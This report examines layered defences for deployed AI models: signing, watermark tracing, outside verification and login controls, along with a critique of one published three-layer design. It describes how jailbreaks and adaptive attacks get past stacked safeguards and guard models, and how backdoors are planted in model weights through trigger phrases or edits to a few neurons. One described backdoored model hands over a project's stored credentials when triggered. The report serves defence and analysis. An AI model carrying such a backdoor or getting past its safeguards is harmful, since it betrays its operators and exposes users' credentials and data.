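# Layered security for deployed AI models: federated verification, watermark tracing and multifactor authentication

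## What can go wrong with a deployed model, and what each layer is meant to stop

A deployed model is a trained AI model that answers requests, either through an online service or on a customer's own machines. Most people use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, through an online service, where the model runs in someone else's data centre and the customer sees only the text it returns. Someone can steal a deployed model, tamper with its file, swap it for a cheaper one, rewrite its instructions or misuse its output, and no single safeguard protects against all of these.

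Layered security combines safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still faces another. One possible design for deployed models has three layers. Federated verification has several parties check a model, its outputs or its ownership, so that nobody has to trust just one of them. Watermark tracing hides a mark in text or in the model itself so that an investigator can trace the text or model to a source. Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires at least two different kinds of evidence to log in, such as a password and a hardware key. Here it protects the accounts that can reach or change the model.

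### From question to reply

In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist asks an assistant about a drug interaction. The software company behind the assistant is the application builder. Its program combines the question with standing instructions (the system prompt), may add a few pages from a drug database, and sends everything through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which one program calls another. The request goes to the provider, which runs the model, either directly or through a reseller. The provider processes it alongside other customers' requests, counts the tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate, and by which providers bill) and returns a reply. The developer that trained the model may or may not be the provider.

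*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on models sold as services, divides these services into five layers: the supply of the model, the serving engine, the interface with its metering, the assembly of the prompt, and the output. It also identifies five trust boundaries, places where one party has reason to distrust another. Four run between client and interface, between customers who share a serving engine, between customer and provider, and between the provider and its suppliers of data and model files. The fifth lies inside the prompt, where the builder's instructions, the user's question and text from outside sources appear together. Current models have no point at which to enforce this last boundary, because they receive all the text as one sequence of tokens.

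Six classes of adversary go with these boundaries:

- a user who can only send queries
- a customer who uploads training data to adapt the model
- someone who plants text in a page or document that the application will retrieve
- an observer who learns things from timing or packet sizes
- a provider or intermediary that cheats
- a supplier who tampers with data or model files

The pharmacist, at the end of all this, holds a paragraph of text with nothing in it to show which model wrote it.

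### Five harms

The first risk is theft of the model's weights, because it can defeat many other protections. The weights are the billions of numbers a model learned in training, and whoever holds them can run, copy or change the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos explains that a company running a closed model can put safeguards around it, while anyone with the weights can bypass them. He was talking about weights that developers publish on purpose, but the same applies to stolen ones. According to the same article, Anthropic's control of its own closed system helped it catch accounts whose use of its model Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic could not monitor a thief's private copy in this way. Some weights can also be stolen without a break-in.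 Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that recovered one layer of OpenAI production models for less than $20 by sending queries through the API. One layer is only a small part of a model, and providers have since restricted the features that the attack relied on.

An altered file is a subtler problem, because the owner still has the model and may not notice the change. Somebody between the developer and the serving machine can change the weights or hide code that runs when a computer loads the file. One scan of Hugging Face, a public library of models, found 91 models containing such malicious code. The usual defence starts with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches. An attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the published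 hash too, so the publisher adds a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *LLM Scalability Risk for Agentic-AI and Model Supply Chain Security*, built a small prototype that hashes and signs a model file after training and refuses to load any file that fails the check.

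When a service secretly substitutes one model for another, the file it runs may be genuine, but it isn't the model the customer paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models in regions where the official service is closed. It found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. It also tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each offer one model) at three of the resellers, using a tool that compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) looked like a different model from the one advertised. At one reseller, "GPT-4o-mini" answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

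Tests like this can flag an honest endpoint (a false positive) or pass a dishonest one (a false negative). Zhang and colleagues set up three honest and three dishonest endpoints and measured a false positive rate of 3% and a false negative rate of 5%. At 3%, a batch of 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the eleven failures. Their test endpoints lacked the quirks of a live reseller, though, so the false positive rate may be higher in practice. Even at 3%, most flags would be wrong where cheating is rare. If 10 of 1,000 endpoints were dishonest, the test would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 30 honest ones, so about three flags in four would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that a match with another model supports a suspicion of substitution, but proves neither the model's identity nor an intent to deceive.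 In two of their eleven failures, requests for Gemini-2.0-flash returned output resembling the newer Gemini-2.5-flash, which would be an unusual substitution for a seller trying to cheat customers.

Someone can change how a deployed model behaves by editing its instructions, without replacing the model. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one of these questions was about a baseball player's salary. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company also admitted that whoever made the change had got around its code review.

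Outsiders can reach a system prompt too. In February 2026 the security firm CodeWall used an autonomous agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the agent found 22 endpoints that required no login. It then used SQL injection, which hides database commands in ordinary input, to gain read and write access to the production database, which held 95 system prompts. An attacker could have quietly changed the assistant's behaviour for 43,000 users, a figure given in The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. McKinsey says it fixed the flaws within hours and that outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. Michael D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that CodeWall did not publish its exact attack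 inputs, so some of the account relies on the firm's own claims.

A model's output can be misused even when every part of the service works as designed. One study in the review by Zhou and colleagues counted 212 malicious services on underground markets. Some ran on public model APIs, with prompts that bypassed the model's refusals, and others used uncensored models directly. Once the text is in a phishing email, the provider's controls no longer apply to it.

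### Three kinds of integrity

Checking whether anyone has interfered with a model means checking three kinds of integrity. File integrity means that the model file is the one its publisher released, unchanged. A tampered download breaks it. Service integrity means that the model answering is the one promised, and that the bill matches what was promised. The Qwen model sold as GPT-4o-mini would break it. Behavioural integrity means that the model follows its intended policy and instructions. Grok's off-topic replies about South African politics broke it.

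Zhou and colleagues give service integrity a formal definition. For every request $x$ in the agreed workload,

$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(S,x) = \pi(\tau_S(x)).$$

Here $M^*$ is the model in the contract and $S$ is whatever actually serves the request. A model can give different replies to the same prompt, so $S(x)$ and $M^*(x)$ are distributions of replies, and $D$ is an agreed measure of how far apart they are. The allowance $\epsilon$ covers harmless numerical differences between machines. For billing, $\tau_S(x)$ is the number of tokens the service actually used, $\pi$ is the published price formula and $c$ is the amount billed. A customer who sees only individual replies cannot detect a breach of either condition. Zhou and colleagues also put malicious model files under service integrity, but keeping file integrity separate is more useful here because an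 engineer can check a file without querying the model.

Each kind can fail while the others hold. A provider can load an unaltered file, serve the promised model, have it follow every instruction, and still overcount the tokens. Overcounting is easiest with reasoning models, because their hidden reasoning is billed and is often more than ten times as long as the visible answer. Changing a comment in a model file makes the hash check fail but leaves the model's answers unchanged. In the Grok case, the file and the service were both sound by xAI's account. If a publisher trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it, the signature is valid and the user receives the poisoned model unaltered.

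Service integrity also requires more than the right model name. Zhang and colleagues' fingerprint test identified all three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash as that model, but their accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam averaged about 37%, against 83.82% for Google's own endpoint. Nobody outside the resellers knows why. If the customer had contracted for the official model under the same settings, a gap that wide would seem to breach the first condition whatever the cause, and it would matter much more to the pharmacist than the name.

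### What each layer can stop

The layers line up with the harms only loosely.

| Harm | Federated verification | Watermark tracing | MFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Can help settle whose model a suspect copy is | Can show whose copy leaked, after the leak | Stops a thief who has only a staff password |
| Altered file | Several parties can recheck hash and signature | Little use | Protects accounts that can publish or replace the file |
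| Substituted model | Its main purpose | Little use to the customer | No use if the provider or reseller is the cheat |
| Changed instructions | Can catch the change if the checkers test behaviour | No use | Stops an outsider with a stolen password, not an insider |
| Misuse of output | Little use | Can link a text to a model, if the mark survives | Little use if the abuser is a paying customer |

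Authentication establishes who is asking but does not settle what that person may do once logged in. Stronger authentication would probably not have stopped either of the changed-prompt cases. xAI responded by adding a check to stop its own employees changing the prompt without review, which suggests that the person responsible already had legitimate access and could have logged in with a hardware key. At McKinsey, the 22 exposed endpoints required no login, so a stronger one on the front page would not have protected them. MFA still matters against stolen passwords, but changes also need review, and no endpoint should bypass the login.

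### Two meanings of federated verification

"Federated verification" has no settled definition and could refer to two quite different activities. In one, several parties check a model that is already running. For instance, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses an auditor to help check whether a host has swapped the model. *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to text. The provider embeds a watermark using its own secret key and the public keys of several chosen parties, so that they can detect it too.

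The other activity belongs to federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model by sending in updates while keeping their data to themselves. The aim there is to establish who owns the resulting model or who leaked it. *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) describes a framework, FedIPR, in which each participant embeds a private watermark in its local copy and later checks for it in the merged model. *EmbTracker* (2026) marks each participant's copy so that a leaked one can be traced to its holder.

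*Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* (2022) describes a procedure in which the owner of a jointly trained model gives secret test inputs to an arbitrator, who runs them through a suspect's API and counts how many of the answers match. A match rate at or above a set threshold counts as proof of ownership, and the threshold controls the chance of a false positive. But the procedure requires a fully trustworthy arbitrator, and federated verification, as defined above, tries to avoid relying on such a party.

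Federated login, which is different from federated verification, lets a person sign in at one organisation with an account from another, as when an employee opens an outside tool with a company account. It checks only the person's identity, so a service with flawless federated login can still serve the wrong model.

### Where the research has gone

Zhou and colleagues searched four literature databases for work up to June 2026 and found 2,316 records, 1,487 after removing duplicates. After screening, they read 268 in full and kept 91. They added 29 more by following citations and running extra searches on thinly covered topics. The final 120 include 52 studies of attacks, 18 measurements or benchmarks, and 50 defences. One author classified all of them, and a second independently classified a random 30. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 depending on the question, where 0 is chance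 and 1 is perfect agreement.

Of the 120 studies, 53 (44.2%) concern behavioural integrity, while 16 (13.3%) concern service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability, which includes watermarks. The true gap could be larger, because Zhou and colleagues took only a representative sample of the huge literature on behaviour. But five is surely an undercount of the studies on accountability, since their 50 defences omit, for example, the multi-detector watermark of 2024. The percentages describe only this collection of papers, though the imbalance probably exists in the field as well.

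The finding about customers depends less on the sampling. Ten of the defences use cryptography or special hardware to protect customers against the provider, and all ten need the provider's cooperation. In all, 20 defences protect against a dishonest or prying provider, and customers can deploy six of them on their own. Five of those disguise or withhold sensitive parts of a prompt. The sixth statistically compares an API's output with that of the genuine weights, which customers of a closed model do not have. None of the seven groups of standards and laws that Zhou and colleagues examined requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request. The software company in the pharmacist's case therefore has to find a provider willing to submit to checks, which is perhaps the best practical argument for bringing in outside verifiers.

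The review barely covers staff logins. None of its 50 defences is a login control, and none of its six adversary classes is an attacker using a stolen employee password, presumably because it excludes general cloud security unrelated to running models. The evidence for MFA therefore has to come from other sources.

There is even less evidence about combinations, and none of the 120 studies tests how mechanisms at different layers of the service work together. Searches of arXiv and the open web late in 2026 found no proposal that joins federated verification, watermark tracing and MFA, though several include part of this combination. The multi-detector watermark combines two of the ideas, and the prototype of Ahi and colleagues protects the model file. *Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a full layered design. Its output layer pairs a hidden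 watermark with a compliance review, so that an operator can trace abusive text as well as block it.

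## A published three-layer defence and what its numbers support

*Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models*, which Xiaoyan Zhang, Dongyang Lyu and Xiaoqi Li first posted in August 2025, describes a three-layer defence. A filter checks what users type, extra training and random noise harden the model, and a final step reviews and marks its output. A running risk score adjusts all three layers. The design has no outside verifier or login controls, but its output marking is meant to do the same job as watermark tracing. The paper reports a success rate for every layer, but those rates need closer examination.

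### One request through the layers

Suppose a user asks a bank's chatbot for a poem whose verses explain how to break into a computer network. Zhang, Lyu and Li use disguised requests like this as a test case. At the input, the defence checks the request against fixed patterns for known attack phrases and finds no match. BERT, a small language model from 2018, then scores the request from 0 to 1 for malicious intent, and a high score stops it. A separate tracker follows the whole conversation, and three risky rounds in a row trigger a block and human review.

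If the poem request gets through, it reaches a model that the operator has trained on earlier attacks. Staff label the requests that the filter blocked, and the operator trains the model on them every 24 hours. An attack that the filter misses never enters this training set, so the model isn't trained on the attacks it must resist without the filter's help. The noise at this layer follows differential privacy, a method that limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record from the finished model. It protects the people whose data went into training but doesn't defend against the poem request.

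Fixed rules and a second classifier check the reply before the user sees it. This classifier is RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, so the same disguises may well work against it. If the reply passes, the system stores a fingerprint of the text with the user's network address and the time, and adds invisible characters to the reply.

The risk score decides how strict all this is. Below 0.35 the system only monitors. From 0.35 it masks sensitive data, from 0.60 it rolls the model back to an earlier version, and from 0.75 it blocks in real time. Zhang, Lyu and Li define the score in two ways, though. The first is

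$$R=\sqrt{T^2+I^2},$$

where $T$ combines how frequent and how stealthy the attacks are, and $I$ combines data leakage, model bias and loss of availability. If $T$ and $I$ each run from 0 to 1, $R$ can reach about 1.41, on a scale that stops at 1. The experiments use a different formula, 0.409 times the frequency of sensitive words plus 0.591 times the rate of abnormal API calls. On that formula, a politely worded poem request from a user with an ordinary record scores close to zero.

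Two of the adjustments also seem to weaken the defence when risk is high. The alarm normally sounds when 15% of calls look abnormal, but the formula raises this threshold as risk increases, reaching 19.5% in finance at maximum risk. The output review shifts most of its weight to the fixed rules at high risk because they are faster. By the paper's own account, these rules have blind spots for reworded attacks, so the review would rely mostly on the check least able to recognise the poem.

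### How the output marking works

The first mark is the fingerprint, which the system makes by joining the reply to a 128-bit secret key and running the result through SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output. An investigator who later finds the text repeats the calculation with the same key and looks for the result in the request log. This works almost perfectly for an exact copy, as long as the log still exists.

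If someone changes "large" to "big", about half of the 256 bits flip, and the new fingerprint bears no useful resemblance to the stored one, so the investigator can't look for a near match. An email program that moves a line break can have the same effect. This sensitivity helps when checking a model file but is a drawback when tracing misused text, because the person misusing the text is free to edit it.

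The second mark uses zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. They have ordinary uses, such as controlling how letters join in Persian or combining several emoji into one, so their presence does not prove that a text is marked. A short program can delete them all without changing the visible words, and retyping the text also removes them. Zhang, Lyu and Li offer this mark as a defence against attackers who reword a reply, but if another model rewrites the reply, the new text need not contain the invisible characters.

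There is a more basic problem. The published code puts the same three invisible characters into every reply, and they depend on neither the secret key nor the user. The paper also gives a formula for placing the characters, and it depends only on position in the text. At best, then, the mark shows that a text passed through some system that uses this scheme. It can't show which user asked for it, and anyone could paste the same characters into a text of their own. Only the hash and the log can lead to a user, and one edited word defeats the hash. (Statistical text watermarks avoid part of this difficulty by placing the pattern in the choice of words.)

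### Where the numbers come from

The headline figures have very different kinds of support.

| Figure | What it describes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | Tracing by hash and request log | No citation and no described test |
| 95% | Tracing by invisible characters | A citation to a general overview of the field |
| 94.7% | Tracing after someone has edited the text | The paper's own test, with no sample size |
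| 2.3% | False positives when detecting the mark, down from 25% | A citation to "related research" |
| 89% | Jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) stopped at the input, up from 37% | The paper's own test |
| 3.8% | Success of attacks that infer whether a record was in the training data, down from 28% | The paper's own test |

The 98% figure is the weakest. Earlier versions of the paper cited Bu, Li and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection in DApps Leveraging Fine-Tuned LLM*, as its source. That work trains language models to find flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and has no experiment on tracing text. The current version gives the number without the citation. The reference for the 2.3% figure has a similar problem, since in at least one version it leads to a 2023 work about using language models to write theses and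 dissertations.

Zhang, Lyu and Li do at least claim the 94.7% as their own result. They report it for texts altered by swapping synonyms or deleting paragraphs, which is hard to reconcile with the mechanism, because the hash survives neither change. The invisible characters might survive an edit that missed them, but they don't identify anyone. The paper's summary of results calls the figure "tamper resistance" rather than tracing, so perhaps it counts texts in which some mark was still detectable, which would be a real but much smaller achievement than tracing.

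Without the sample size, readers also can't tell how precise the 94.7% rate is. If it reflects 18 successes in 19 texts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to nearly 100%, whereas 947 successes in 1,000 would narrow that range to about 93% to 96%.

Other numbers are inconsistent. The paper compares its false positive rate with that of GUARDIAN, an earlier layered defence, but gives GUARDIAN's rate as 8.2% in the experiments and 16.5% in the conclusion. It reports that text quality on medical questions fell by 0.38, from 0.85 to 0.82, but the difference is 0.03. The 89% for stopped jailbreaks also appears as an F1 score of 0.89 for the input filter. An F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, so 0.89 does not mean the filter caught 89% of attacks.

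The test data also cast doubt on the interception and tracing figures. One of the public datasets is BOLD, which Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) introduced in *BOLD* as the Bias in Open-Ended Language Generation Dataset. It contains 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia, and researchers use it to test whether a model writes differently about, say, women and men. One version of the three-layer paper expanded the acronym as "Barcode of Life Data Systems", a database of DNA sequences for identifying species. That may be a simple slip, but BOLD contains neither jailbreaks nor watermarked text, so even the right dataset could not support the figures. Zhang, Lyu and Li also used synthetic attacks written by GPT-4 and anonymised industry data, and any support would have to come from those.

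The experiments may have happened, but a company choosing a defence would be unwise to rely on any of these percentages until someone else reproduces them.

### The arithmetic of independent and shared failure

The usual case for layers rests on multiplication. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, if layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability $\prod_i m_i$. Take three layers that each miss 10% of attacks. Together they miss $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, or 0.1%. (All the figures in this example are illustrative, not measurements.)

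Now add a single cause that defeats every layer at once. Suppose that in 5% of cases the attacker holds a stolen administrator account, which can switch off the filter, replace the model and delete the logs. In the other 95% the layers still fail independently. The joint miss rate is then

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.051,$$

or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the earlier figure. Better layers barely help. If each one missed 5% instead of 10%, the total would still be about 5.0%. Halving the rate of stolen accounts would bring it down to about 2.6%. In this example, at least, the money should go into protecting the account.

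Layers can also share weaknesses in a less dramatic way, by finding the same attacks difficult. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that see the same input:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. If two layers each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% when the misses are independent and 5.5% when their correlation is 0.5. The second layer is still worth having in the correlated case, because it nearly halves the misses, but it helps far less than it would if the misses were independent.

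Engineers met this problem long before language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which examines whether the checks on an AI agent's actions fail independently, cites work by Knight and Leveson on programs written separately to do the same job. Engineers hoped such programs would fail on different inputs, but their failures were not independent.

Nobody can do this multiplication for the three-layer design, because its layers are not three chances to stop the same attack. The input filter tries to stop jailbreaks, the noise protects training data, and the marking acts only after a reply has left the system. The filter, the model's own refusals and the output review do all face the same request, but Zhang, Lyu and Li don't report how often all three fail together.

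### Stacked defences under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the target's defence. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a layered defence that stopped every ordinary attack on one set of harmful requests. But an attack designed for layered defences succeeded on 71% of the same requests, and a version prepared without access to the target succeeded on 33%.

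Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether layers fail together. They placed seven safeguards around a small open model and ran automated attacks adapted to each safeguard, using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They repeated the work on a second model. Some requests are easier to get answered than others whatever the defence, so they measured a baseline by running the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards. Success in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. Five of the 21 possible pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, but by at most 0.026, which is too small a difference for the experiment to detect.

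The safeguards failed on many of the same requests, so their failures were not independent. The experiment could not show that any two safeguards shared a weakness beyond some requests being easy for the attacker. For pairs that did not include the guard model (a separate AI model that classifies requests and replies), differences in difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between their failures. The cause may matter little to an operator, because the easy requests get through several layers either way.

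Most of the seven safeguards also added almost no protection. Without any defence, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model cut this to 3%, one other safeguard cut it to 65%, and the remaining five had no clear effect. But a different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time. One safeguard that reads the model's internal activity was good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in ordinary testing, but it blocked none of the attack prompts. High accuracy on a fixed test set, which is roughly what the three-layer paper reports for its input filter, is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will stop an attacker who adapts.

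Both models date from 2023, and Alotaibi and Ahmed chose the main one because it was weakly protected and would give them failures to compare. The attack rarely succeeded on the better-protected model, and the estimates for it were less precise. The exact rates probably don't carry over to a current commercial service. A more general warning is that testing safeguards one at a time can overstate how well a stack performs. Alotaibi and Ahmed's estimates from such tests were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to judge. They also predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%.

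## Signed and locked model files

A check on a model file can establish definitively whether every bit matches what the publisher released, whereas a jailbreak filter has to estimate what a user intends. Ahi and colleagues built such a check into their prototype with hashes and digital signatures. In April 2025, Google, working with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, released the first stable version of a free, general-purpose library that publishers can use to sign models.

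A signature does nothing to stop theft, but encryption can help by keeping the weights unreadable except on approved hardware.

### How a publisher signs a model

Suppose the software company behind the pharmacist's assistant stops using an online service and installs an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, on the hospital's own servers. The model downloads as a folder containing the weights, usually in several large files, along with small files that describe the model's structure and how it splits text into tokens, and sometimes program code. An attacker who tampers with one of the small files can change the model's behaviour or attack the computer that loads it, so the signature has to cover the whole folder.

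Signing and checking take four steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest.
4. Before loading the model, the company's software verifies the signature, hashes its own copy of every file and compares the results with the manifest.

The check fails if someone has changed any of the files. It can also catch deleted or added files, because the folder no longer matches the list.

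Google recommends repeating the check whenever someone uploads a model to a public library, chooses it for an application, or uses it as the starting point for further training. Different companies often handle these stages, and each handover gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the model. Google expects signing to prevent most of the tampering it identified along this route, but only if the machines that trained the model had not been compromised.

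According to NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity*, the company already signs every model in its NIM microservices, which are packaged models for customers to deploy.

### Signing with a login

Traditionally, a publisher signs files with a secret key that it keeps for months or years. Anyone who steals the key can sign files in the publisher's name until somebody notices the theft. Google recommends Sigstore, a set of free tools and services that replaces the long-lived key with a login.

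The signer's computer creates a new pair of keys, and the signer logs in to an existing account, such as one at GitHub. The account provider issues a token, a signed statement that the signer controls the account. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the account to the new public key and expires after about ten minutes. The signer's software signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log and deletes the secret key. Years later, anyone can still use the log to confirm that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid.

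This leaves no old key for a thief to find. But a thief who can log in as the signer doesn't need one, because Sigstore will issue a valid certificate to anyone who controls the account. The signature is therefore only as trustworthy as the signer's account, which is one reason to protect that account with multifactor authentication. Automated build systems can also sign under their own identity, in which case anyone who can change the build can probably get a signature too.

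The public log is a partial remedy. A publisher can watch it for signatures in its own name that its staff never made, and an attacker can't give one customer a specially signed version without leaving a public trace. But somebody has to watch the log, and customers may load the model before anyone notices a bad signature.

The customer also has to know whose signature to expect. In May 2026 an impostor on Hugging Face copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information, and added a program that installed data-stealing malware on Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports roughly 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated the count. The impostor could have put a valid signature on the whole folder, including the malware. A signature check would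 have protected customers only if it accepted no signature except OpenAI's.

### Provenance before behaviour

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA on the risks of open-weight models. The guidance's main rule, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, is "establish provenance before behavior". A company should first use a signature to confirm that it has the file the publisher released, and only then test how the model behaves. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. The reasoning is that testing cannot establish what a file is, because tests reveal only how the model responds to the inputs the testers thought of.

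A test by the security firm ProjectDiscovery supports that reasoning. The firm took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase sets off. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* puts the total cost at under $50. The altered model handled all 50 ordinary test requests correctly and issued the attacker's command in response to all 50 requests containing the phrase. When the firm ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the phrase made the model hand over the project's stored credentials.

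Fifty out of fifty is a small sample, so the true rates could be as low as about 93%. Even so, a company that tested the model without knowing the phrase would have had little chance of finding the backdoor. If Alibaba had signed the original file and someone had passed off the altered one as Alibaba's, a signature check would have exposed the change before any testing.

Many people download altered models on purpose. The "abliterated" models in ProjectDiscovery's title are copies edited to remove their tendency to refuse requests. These copies can never match the original developer's signature. The person who edited a copy can sign it, and that signature will be valid even if the same person planted a backdoor. The original developer's signature is likewise valid on a model with a flaw the developer overlooked. In either case the customer learns whom to blame, which may deter some attackers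 but doesn't make the model safe.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, which plants a backdoor without retraining by changing fewer than ten neurons that the model rarely uses. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. An attacker would need access to the weights, which Microsoft says could come through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system.

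Signing detects tampering by an intruder in the storage system, because files changed after the publisher signed them fail the signature check. It does not detect a backdoor that an intruder in the development pipeline adds before signing, because the publisher then signs the altered weights. Someone who controls the signer's account can also evade the check by altering the model at any time and signing it again.

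To catch such edits, Microsoft recommends comparing every new version of a model with the original. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) usually makes small changes across many weights, whereas an implanted backdoor of this type makes large changes in a few places. The comparison works only if the engineer has a genuine copy of the original, and a signature is a good way to confirm this. Signing the base model is therefore useful even to a company that intends to run an edited version.

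Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot suspicious edits when asked to look for them. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false positive rates or costs for this method. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an agent would catch edits designed to evade it. That second objection seems right, because some safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment performed badly against adaptive attacks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) had already presented research towards a backdoor scanner, but a Microsoft researcher on the Lazarus project says that no scan can prove a model safe.

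The follow-up to the joint guidance focuses on how models behave. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that in December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training methods built with Microsoft and others. These may help a company find and reduce ordinary weaknesses in a model, but are unlikely to find a backdoor unless a test includes its trigger.

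### Working out a model's origin from its weights

If a model is unsigned, an engineer can still look for evidence of its origin in the weights. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and an uploader can describe a modified copy as an original. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit estimates whether two models share an ancestor (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*).

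The kit first compares the files that describe each model's structure. If they are identical, it classifies the models as related without opening the weights. This shortcut is questionable because developers can train separate models with the same structure, so a match doesn't show that the weights have a common origin.

If the structure is inconclusive, the kit computes five measures from the weights. The first compares how the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, lie relative to each other. The second compares the embeddings' sizes, which partly reflect how common each token was in training. The third compares the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes. The fourth compares how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last. The fifth compares individual weights in matching layers, which are almost uncorrelated in separately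 trained models. The kit combines the available measures into a score from 0 to 1. Cisco's evaluation used a threshold of 0.70.

The score leaves out the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because unrelated models often share one. For example, StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer and would look related if the score included it.

In tests by Cisco, its vendor, the kit correctly classified 107 of 111 pairs of models (96.4%), of which 55 were related and 56 unrelated. The other published rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes in structure, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers, although that explains the missed pairs better than the false match.

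One false match in 56 is a rate of about 1.8%, but with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 10%. The kit's other mode compares one model with the fingerprints of roughly 150 known models. At 1.8% per comparison, scanning a model unrelated to any of them would produce two or three false matches on average. Ordinary scans may produce fewer, because the benchmark included deliberately difficult pairs.

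A correct match does not show whether a model has been tampered with. The kit recognised all the standard fine-tuned copies in Cisco's benchmark, so it would presumably identify ProjectDiscovery's model as a relative of Qwen. That would be correct but would not reveal the backdoor. The kit may be most useful for identifying the base model when the uploader has lied about it. An engineer can then download the original weights and make the comparison that Microsoft recommends.

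### Locking the weights to approved hardware

A developer who sends weights to a customer normally has to rely on the contract, because nothing technical prevents the customer from copying the files to another machine. To enforce the contract, the developer needs to know what software the customer's machine is running. Hardware attestation is meant to provide this information.

Attestation begins with measurement, which here means hashing software as it loads. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a system that uses the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. As the machine starts, the system records hashes of the firmware, the startup program and critical system files. The chip can then sign these hashes so that someone can check them remotely.

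Aguirre and Millet used this to tie a model's weights to the code and data that produced them, which goes further than a publisher's signature. Their prototype covered only fine-tuning, on one cloud service, and no outside party had audited it. It could prove that a publisher had trained on a particular dataset, but it couldn't detect poisoned data, so someone still had to check whether the dataset was safe.

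The Weight Custody Manifest applies attestation to a finished model. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads on hardware designed to hide them from the machine's operator, released it in September 2026 as an open standard, still in developer preview. An OPAQUE executive says in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the scheme "protects the model from the customer".

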